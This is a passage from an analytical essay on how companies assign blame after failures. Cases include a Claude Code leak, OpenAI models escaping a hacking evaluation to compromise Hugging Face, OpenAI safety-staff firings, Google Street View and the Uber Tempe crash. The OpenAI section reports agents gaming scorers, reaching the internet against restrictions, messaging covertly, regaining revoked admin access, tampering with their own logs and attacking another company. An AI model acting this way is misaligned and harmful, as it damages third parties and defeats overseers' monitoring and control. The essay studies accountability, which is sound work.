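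Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, also blamed "process errors" and linked them to the "incredibly rapid release cycle" of Claude Code, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. He did not say that Anthropic would slow down. Management sets the release schedule, so this explanation was more candid than blaming human error. It was also rather flattering to Anthropic, since customers and investors tend to like companies that release new features quickly.

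A nearly identical mistake had exposed an earlier version of Claude Code in February 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days*. Anthropic removed that version and took the code down, but 13 months later its release process could still publish the source code by accident. Cherny is therefore probably right that the process was at fault, but Anthropic had already had one chance to fix it.

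### Clearing a product and opening a review

Cherny said that his team had made "a few improvements to the automation", with a couple more to come. He did not describe them in the posts that the press quoted. One useful improvement would be software that refuses to publish any package containing a debugging file or a link to the source code, because it would work even if the person doing the release were tired or rushed. Anthropic can write a detailed account, as it did a few weeks later about Claude Code's declining quality.

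Amazon and Anthropic both began their explanations with a human mistake, but used it differently. By writing "user error" and "not AI", Amazon told readers they need not look at Kiro. Yet the way Kiro inherited its operator's permissions was one of the things that most needed attention, and an engineer who accepted Amazon's explanation might have left it unchanged. At Anthropic, Cherny directed engineers to the manual step and why a person was still doing it by hand.

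A weakness of his principle is that if no individual is ever at fault, it can be difficult to say who was responsible for a process that failed twice in the same way. Somebody at Anthropic decided after February 2025 how much of the release to automate, and Cherny's posts don't make clear whether that person, or anyone else, is now accountable for the result.

Anthropic had the better attitude toward its staff, but Amazon gave outsiders the more specific remedy. Mandatory peer review is a definite commitment, even if its scope is vague. A customer or an auditor could ask AWS to show that an agent can no longer delete a live environment with only one engineer's approval. They could not check Anthropic's remedy in the same way, because they do not know what it automated, and would learn that it had failed only if another release went wrong.

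## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: models, staff decisions and dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests of their hacking ability got out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. That summer, OpenAI explained this serious failure mainly by what its models had done and blamed no employee, which was nearly the opposite of Amazon's decision to blame a person and clear its AI tool.

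Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. By July 20, OpenAI had evidence that its own models had carried out the intrusion, and it announced this on July 21.

### OpenAI's account

On August 26 OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are mostly about the models. The company identified four patterns in their behavior: they cheated to get higher scores, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated through channels OpenAI had not given them for that purpose, and took on goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

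Several of these explanations point to OpenAI's own training and testing practices. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which can make them more likely to do it again. It had run the tests without several safeguards that it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It was also not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. Removing filters makes sense in a test of maximum ability, but a monitor that only observes would not have lowered the scores. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

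The company also admitted that its staff had missed warnings, but it worded the admission differently in two documents published on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". The company thus conceded only in the summary that the response ought to have been faster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both quoted the "could have" wording.

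In the summary, OpenAI went further and listed weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the factors that contributed to the incident. But it also wrote that the technical report covered technical lessons and that it was still reviewing its response to such incidents separately. The most detailed public account therefore explains the agents' behavior at length but gives little of the reasoning behind the staff's decisions.

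### What staff saw and decided

OpenAI's technical report does include enough dates to reconstruct the main decisions.

- Around May 26: An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal tools. It also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has not explained what the team did about it.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
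- July 5: After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal tool. Staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6, Universal Time.
- July 7: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were on the public internet again just after midnight, Universal Time, at the start of July 8. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.
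- July 19: Another alert arrived at 12:03 p.m. Universal Time. Responders began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours later.
- July 20: OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and blocked the evaluation from running.
- July 23: Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack.
- July 25: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model responsible, along with models derived from it.
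- July 29: Staff found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down.

Published accounts give different dates for the first signs. The Next Web put them in late May. CyberScoop wrote that the behavior emerged more than two months before the incident. The narrative in OpenAI's report begins on May 8, when an agent tried and failed to get online, but its closing timeline starts on April 20, when agents first wrote a file of their own to the internal tool.

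Most of these dates are compatible, because some refer to what the agents did and others to what people knew. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the April file at the time. The relevant date for judging the staff is when somebody saw something, which OpenAI says was "as early as late May". The May 26 date is approximate, because the technical report places the team's observation "around the same time" as an event on that day.

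The advice of June 27 may have seemed reasonable that day, though it looks bad in hindsight because the first compromise at Hugging Face came two weeks later. The evaluation asked models to find and exploit security flaws, so a responder could easily have mistaken suspicious activity for expected behavior. But the responders had also identified the message board, which was not part of the test.

The discovery of the message board does not seem to have reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent" to them, although on-call staff had identified the board a week earlier and another team had seen it in use a month before that. The leaders fixed the security weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations restarted two days after the alert.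 OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, even by job title.

The failure to act on the May sighting may have done the most harm. During May and June, OpenAI was training research models, including the one that later drove the attack. OpenAI says agents based on that model trained while the message board and unintended internet access were available. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common as training went on. If the team's observation had reached someone who could halt the training, the model might have picked up less of the behavior that OpenAI later blamed.

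The responders of July 19 are harder to fault, because they began stopping the evaluation the same day. OpenAI knew by July 20 that its models had probably attacked another company, but it did not stop all training and use of the main model until five days later. The version found on July 29 suggests that the company lacked a complete, current list of where its most dangerous model was running.

OpenAI's remedies address these gaps and, like Amazon's new review rule, are evidence of what was missing. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

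### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings of its own investigation. It also gave two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to its records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, thanked OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff and providing about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, and said this set an excellent precedent.

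Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period starts on the day the evaluations resumed and excludes the sighting in May, the advice in June and the response to the outage, as well as everything that happened after OpenAI learned what its models had done. Although the two organizations could find out a great deal about the agents, they could learn hardly anything about the decisions that had let them continue. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests.

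The company whose conduct was in question had chosen the dates. There may be an innocent explanation, since the attack took place that week and a 91-page analysis of it was already a lot of work for a brief investigation. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt the company's researchers had given the agents. The prompt would show what the researchers had asked for, and it is one of the few pieces of evidence about human instructions that would be easy to publish.

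### The objection to "rogue" agents

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar argue that the usual description of the incident helps OpenAI. They object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" because these words suggest that the machines had intentions. In their view, a model's outputs result from human processes and decisions. OpenAI's managers set the goals, decided how tightly to restrict the agents and could have stopped the runs. An official inquiry that begins by asking why the model misbehaved therefore risks "building the company's defense for it".

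They prefer to call such failures "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. To make this point, they compiled their own list of OpenAI's decisions over the 64 days from the sighting on May 26 to the last shutdown on July 29.

Their list is largely accurate, but they sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. They write that OpenAI ignored the warning signs in May, but the public evidence shows only that a team saw them and that no effective response followed. Their entry for June 27 mentions the agents' 70,000 messages. That figure comes from METR and Redwood, whose work concentrated on the week of the attack, so it probably describes a later message board and not what the on-call staff were looking at. The count of 64 days fairly measures how long the problem lasted, but only about 46 of those days came before the first compromise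 at Hugging Face.

Nguyen and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did stop the agents once it decided to, which supports their claim. But in early July its staff had tried to cut off the agents' access by rebuilding the tool and removing credentials, and the agents were back online within about a day of the restart. Controlling them was possible but harder than the article implies, and the responders may not have known how much harder.

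### Why the models' behavior still matters

The opposing view is that the models' behavior was a real cause and should worry outsiders. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack. Both OpenAI and Platformer's writer have interests here, since OpenAI's explanation takes some attention off its managers and the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

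There is still good evidence for this view, because agents in similar circumstances behaved differently. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes reasoning from a few that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The lax environment alone does not easily explain why some agents held back.

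METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most press reports said the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test, but according to METR and Redwood, they had already worked out how to produce those answers. The agents also put a lot of effort into tampering with records of their own actions. No manager is known to have wanted any of this, and an investigator who looked only at permissions and shutdown times would not find out why it happened.

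Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release. This is some evidence that current models tend to do this, although it could also mean that several companies made similar mistakes in running their tests.

One of OpenAI's experiments makes it difficult to separate the two causes. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The tendency was real, but how often it appeared depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI controlled, and training decisions had also shaped the tendency itself. Nguyen and colleagues are right that people are ultimately responsible. They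 are less convincing when they treat the model's behavior as a distraction, because a company that doesn't understand why its models do such things will have trouble deciding which safeguards they need.

### Blaming a model and blaming an employee

A company that blames a model for a safety lapse is acting much like one that blames an employee. In both cases it attributes the lapse to someone or something that management did not direct, and it can present itself as let down. Both explanations are open to the same objection, that someone gave the employee or model its access and someone failed to notice what it was doing.

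Blaming a model is in one respect a weaker excuse than blaming an employee. Employers don't form the characters of the adults they hire, so Babuschkin could suggest that xAI's new recruit had brought bad habits from OpenAI. OpenAI could not shift the blame to anyone else in that way, because it had built the model, chosen what to reward during training and then run it. Any complaint about the model's conduct therefore also applies to OpenAI's own work.

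Removing the culprit is not a reliable remedy either. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is roughly equivalent to dismissing an employee. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, had also taken part in the attack. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. If several models will exploit the same weakness, withdrawing one leaves most of the problem in place.

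A model is easier to investigate than an employee in one respect, because it leaves a written record of its reasoning. Outsiders still don't know why the xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt in February 2025, but METR could read why hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Such reasoning is not a perfect guide to what a model is doing, and the company decides who may read it. Unlike a dismissed employee, a model also can't dispute the company's account in public or in court.

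OpenAI also protected its products from blame, though less bluntly than Amazon. It stressed that the main model was a prototype it had never meant to release, and that its customers' versions have safeguards that the test lacked. Customers would want to know this, but it also locates the danger in the research environment, where outsiders are least able to look.

To its credit, OpenAI did not blame the on-call staff who let the run continue in June, though it could easily have called them careless. Their advice fits an explanation based on individual error better than most of the facts in this case. Like Cherny at Anthropic, the company instead described a weak process. In both cases, readers cannot tell whether anyone senior is answerable for the process.

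### Three dismissals

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust.

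OpenAI did not blame any of the three for the breach or link their dismissals to it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on handling information, but did not say what the violations were. The dismissals are still relevant here because of what the remaining colleagues may have learned from them.

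The three published a joint letter on October 8, and each also gave an account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He said a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out of the building.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing.

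The reason OpenAI gave Wang, she wrote, was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she had asked the IT department to remove it, without success. If this is accurate, OpenAI had left her with permissions she didn't need, much as AWS had left an engineer with broader permissions than expected. Her account, as reported, does not make clear whether she read the executive's email after she stopped needing access, but OpenAI could probably determine this from its logs.

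In the letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's new Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and protect open discussion between its researchers and those elsewhere.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It also shared with reporters an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

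OpenAI's statements to different outlets are not fully consistent. Fortune reported that OpenAI had not linked the dismissals to communication with METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That suggests such work was at least part of the complaint, which would match what Korbak and Balesni say they heard.

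The press also simplified the employees' side. AFP's headline, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), implies that the three lost their jobs for issuing warnings. They suspect something close to that, but they say the reasons the company gave them were contacts with outsiders and an email account.

### Why colleagues might say less

Even if OpenAI's explanation is entirely correct, the dismissals could make its staff more cautious. Korbak's job required him to talk to an outside auditor about a serious failure, and he says he was dismissed over how he did so, without learning what he had done wrong. His former colleagues know even less. An employee who cannot tell which conversation was unacceptable will probably avoid many acceptable ones. The letter describes former colleagues as already "afraid to speak", although its three signatories had an obvious interest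 in saying so.

This kind of caution would be especially harmful at OpenAI, because its failure in the summer was partly a failure of communication. A team saw the agents misbehaving in May, and on-call staff found the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what they were dealing with. New escalation rules will only help if employees are willing to report things that may turn out to be nothing or embarrass another team. Google keeps its incident reviews blameless partly to encourage such reports.

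OpenAI holds secrets that rivals and hostile governments would like to have, so it can't let every employee decide what to share with outsiders. It may also have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel investigation private, including fairness to the people it dismissed. But it could publish general rules, without discussing anyone's conduct, so that employees know what they may tell an auditor and who must approve it.

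The three also warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. Sam Altman had promised in September to expand such access, and OpenAI said after the letter that it was still committed to doing so. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

On October 23, Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview since leaving. Roose and Newton (2026) report in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* that the two said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Less than two weeks later, Nguyen and colleagues called it "telling" that OpenAI had fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The public evidence so far does not establish a connection between the alarms and the firings. It consists of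 the employees' recollections of what managers told them, a company statement without specifics, and the fact that two of the three had been investigating the incident.

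## Google Street View and the Uber crash: one-person accounts under official investigation

OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood could examine. In two older cases, US government investigators chose their own questions and could check an account centered on one person against internal documents, interviews and machine records. Nobody has publicly done this for the changes to Grok. In the first case, Google's Street View cars recorded private data from Wi-Fi networks until 2010. In the second, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

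### Google's first explanation

In 2007 Google began sending out cars to photograph streets, eventually in thirty countries. The cars also carried Wi-Fi receivers to record the names and hardware addresses of nearby networks, which can help a phone work out its location. But the software recorded payload data too, the content people were sending and receiving over any network without a password. According to Privacy International's *Google Street View cars capture open wifi data, fines follow*, Google revealed this in 2010 after a German regulator required an audit, and the data totaled 600 gigabytes.

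"Quite simply, it was a mistake," Google (2010) wrote on its blog that May. An engineer on an experimental project had written code in 2006 that sampled every kind of openly broadcast Wi-Fi data, and a year later another team put the code in the cars. Google added that it would typically have caught only fragments, since the cars kept moving and their equipment changed channels about five times a second. Canada's privacy commissioner found more than fragments, including complete emails, names and telephone numbers, according to EPIC's *FCC Investigation of Google Street View*. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a campaign group that had asked for an American investigation.)

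### What the engineer had told his colleagues

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications networks, opened an inquiry in 2010 and released a heavily redacted report on April 13, 2012. Two weeks later Google published the full text with only people's names removed. The FCC called the author of the code Engineer Doe.

Part of Google's account held up. The FCC attributed the collection to "a deliberate software design decision by one of the Google employees", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Google Street View Pursued Wardriving By Design*. The idea did come from one person, who was working on Street View only as a side project. But he, at least, intended to collect the data, because he wanted to see whether it could be useful in Google's other products.

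In October 2006 he also emailed the whole Street View team a copy of his design document, which set out the plan to collect payload data. According to a press account carried by Consumer Watchdog, he had considered privacy and dismissed the concern, because the cars would not be near any one person for long and Google would not show its users the raw data. The document nevertheless included the task "Discuss privacy considerations with Product Counsel", meaning one of Google's lawyers. IBTimes UK's *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data* reports that this discussion did not take place before the cars went out.

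Computerwoche quotes the FCC's list of the other people involved. Doe specifically told two engineers on the project, one of them a senior manager, that the cars would collect payload data. One engineer checked Doe's code line by line for errors, another modified it, five installed it in the cars, and another drafted software to extract information from the data the cars collected.

All of them, and the project's managers, told the FCC they had not known. The managers said they had not read the design document. TheBlaze (2012) reports that one engineer remembered the document but not any reference to payload data, and that the engineer who had checked the code said he had not noticed what it was for. This last claim is more plausible than it sounds, because he was looking for bugs and the code was collecting payload data as its author intended.

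A senior manager of Street View testified that he had "pre-approved" the design document before Doe wrote it, according to Vator. If that is true, he approved the plan without knowing what it was, and Google's approval step could not have stopped it. If he did read the document, he authorized the collection. Neither possibility fits the claim that an engineer acted behind his employer's back. Engineers could also change the code without their managers' approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, so even a manager who had read the plan carefully might not have known what software the cars were running.

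EPIC went further and wrote that many supervisors and engineers had reviewed the code and the design documents. The passages the press quoted do not quite support that. They show only that many people had access to the design document and several worked with the code. The managers denied having read anything, and the FCC did not prove them wrong.

### The fine, and what it was for

The FCC proposed a $25,000 fine, which Google paid. According to the FCC's record, *Google Inc*, the fine was for willfully and repeatedly violating a directive to respond to a letter of inquiry, not for collecting the data. Google had delayed its search for emails, failed to identify employees, and withheld confirmation that its answers were complete and accurate. Google disagreed, blamed the FCC for the delays, and said it was paying to put the matter behind it.

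Google was slow to provide the emails and names an investigator would need to test a one-person explanation. Emails would show who had heard about the plan, and names would show whom to interview. Google may have had ordinary legal reasons for caution, but while it withheld this material, outsiders had only its own account of a lone engineer.

The FCC took no action over the data collection itself. It found no clear precedent for applying the relevant law, Section 705(a) of the Communications Act, to Wi-Fi networks without passwords. MarTech's *Unredacted FCC Report Shows Google’s “Wi-Spy” Consumer Data Capture Was Intentional* reports that the FCC also said it could not answer "significant factual questions" bearing on the law because Doe had invoked his constitutional right not to testify. Google described the result as a finding that it had complied with the law, which overstated what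 the FCC had found.

### How outsiders judged the explanation

Johannes Caspar, the regulator in Hamburg, reached the clearest verdict. Google told him that it had never intended to store personal data. Caspar did not dispute this, but said the length and scale of the collection could only mean that the company's "internal control mechanisms failed seriously", according to ITPro's *Hamburg fines Google for Street View data breach*.

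The FCC's report led Britain's Information Commissioner's Office to reopen its investigation, and the office later ordered Google to delete the remaining British data within 35 days, according to the notice reproduced by PogoWasRight. In March 2013 Google agreed to pay $7 million to New York, 37 other states and the District of Columbia, as reported in CDRinfo's *Google To Pay $7m To Settle Street View Probe* (2013).

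eWeek's *Google Street View Controversy Continues to Roil* wrote that the FCC's findings contradicted Google's earlier statements and strengthened the belief that its executives had not been straightforward with regulators. A legal blog was more interested in the engineer. The Laboratorium's *Google’s Wardriving* (2012) argued that he had made a mistake but was no legal expert, and that his managers had let him down. It was their job to warn programmers about legally risky areas and to make sure the conversation with the lawyer happened.

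That seems mostly right, though a little kind to the engineer. He wrote down a question for a lawyer and could have asked it himself. But he also sent it to the entire team, so everyone who opened the document had the same chance to notice that nobody had answered it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its inquiry into Herzberg's death. The details here come mainly from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

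At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
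| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Switched back to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any braking |
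| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

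The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash. She looked back at the road about one second before impact, before the alert sounded, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### The brakes that Uber had switched off

Two of Uber's decisions kept the car from braking hard. The first was the one-second delay, which Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The second was not to let the car brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. If the danger remained when the delay ended and the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits, the car would only slow down gradually.

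Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, drove the same model of car at a crash dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

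Uber had real technical reasons for turning off Volvo's automatic braking, but its engineers worked around them after the crash. They moved their radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system would have priority. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic braking on.

### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet to make logging simpler, which let it run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had begun her training in the passenger-seat role. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people per car.

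The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would also have reminded the driver what she was supposed to be doing. Working alone, the driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

Uber could also have monitored its operators through the camera pointed at the driver in each car. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the rest.

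Infrequent checks had found eighteen cases in under a year, which suggested that the job itself led operators to use their phones. Uber took the person approach and dealt with each operator individually. During the same period, it stopped putting a colleague in the passenger seat. There is no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

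### Probable cause and contributing causes

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the "probable cause" of an accident. The agency usually lists contributing causes as well, and the distinction between the two matters a great deal in this case.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber's self-driving division: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in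 safety. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

Someone who read only the first sentence of this finding would come away with a one-person explanation, but listing the operator first does not show that she mattered more. She is usually put first because the crash would probably not have happened if she had been watching. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough. But if Volvo's simulation is roughly right, leaving the car's automatic braking on would probably have prevented the crash too, and a second operator might have. Since the same argument applies to all three failures, it can't be used to rank them, and the operator's stands out because it came last.

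The agency also tells readers that it does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

### The operator's conviction and Uber's settlement

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum less than two weeks after the crash. The Yavapai County Attorney took over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, and announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB did not adopt its findings about the company's safety culture until that November.

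A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020, and nobody else faced criminal charges. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber faced consequences outside the criminal courts. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, laying off Vasquez and her colleagues. Uber also acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job was, according to Streetsblog USA.

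### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, in which the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

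One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on those errors. Elish argues that control was spread across designers, managers, software and crew, but people still tend to look for one person to hold responsible.

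The Tempe crash fits this description in some ways. Uber made the operator its main safeguard in an emergency, and the NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. They get worse as the system gets better, because less happens. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had stopped assigning her a partner, gave her no warning when the software first recognized an emergency, and rarely checked on her.

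However, the fit is poor on the question of control. Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel, she had a clear view, and the streetlights were on. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to fly their plane, whereas Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg.

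The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but that only partly explains it. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull trip. Months of uneventful trips may well have taught her that she could get away with it. Her conduct would then have been predictable, and Uber should have predicted it after catching 18 others, but she still chose to break a rule she knew.

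Both the operator and the company were therefore at fault, and neither's fault does much to lessen the other's. Elish's idea describes who was punished better than it describes who was at fault. One decision by the operator led to a criminal conviction, while the company's decisions about brakes, staffing and supervision led to none. But the operator did not take all the blame, because the NTSB investigated the company as thoroughly as it investigated her and published its findings.

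The idea does not fit Street View, where the engineer designed the system himself and understood it better than anyone. It may fit Amazon's engineer better, if Kiro deleted the live environment while running unattended with permissions someone else had set.

### The evidence that settled each case

The decisive evidence in the Street View case was a design document from October 2006, more than three years before Google had to explain the data collection. The document showed that the engineer intended to collect payload data, and an email showed that he had not hidden it, so neither point depended on anyone's memory or honesty in 2012.

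The rest of the case relied on testimony, and parts of it were never resolved. The managers said they had not read the document, and the FCC had only their word for it. The FCC interviewed only five Google employees and one from Stroz Friedberg, a consulting firm Google had used, and the most important witness refused to testify. EPIC also complained that the FCC trusted Google's description of the American payload data and never examined the data itself. The inquiry disproved the idea of a secret project, but it did not establish who above the engineer had understood what the cars were collecting.

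The NTSB had much better evidence. Uber gave it a comprehensive set of the car's data, whereas Google had not provided a comprehensive set of its emails. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Video showed her taking a phone out of her backpack before the trip and placing it low in the center console, and the police had obtained records from the streaming companies. The phone's screen was not visible on camera, so we can only infer that she was watching the show, but the records all support that inference.

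The NTSB used interviews, policy booklets and disciplinary files to investigate why Uber had one operator in the car and why nobody was checking on her, since machine records could not show this. Sometimes missing records were also evidence. Uber said managers examined recordings at random, but it could not document how often because it had kept a record only when a check found a violation.

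## Experiments on whether blaming an employee persuades people

Few companies that blame an employee face investigators like the NTSB's, and the public usually has only news coverage and the company's own statement to go on. Researchers have tested how people respond to such limited information, mostly by describing a scandal at an invented company and varying the wording between groups of readers. The experiments on self-driving cars involve AI, but most of the others are about businesses such as shops and food companies.

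### A corrupt buyer

In *Who can afford to blame?*, marketing researchers Baghi and Antonetti (2024) report the closest test of a one-person explanation. They had 608 Americans read a news story about a fictional sports retailer. In the story, a court had jailed one of the retailer's senior buyers for taking bribes and falsifying quality records, which let sweatshop clothing into the stores.
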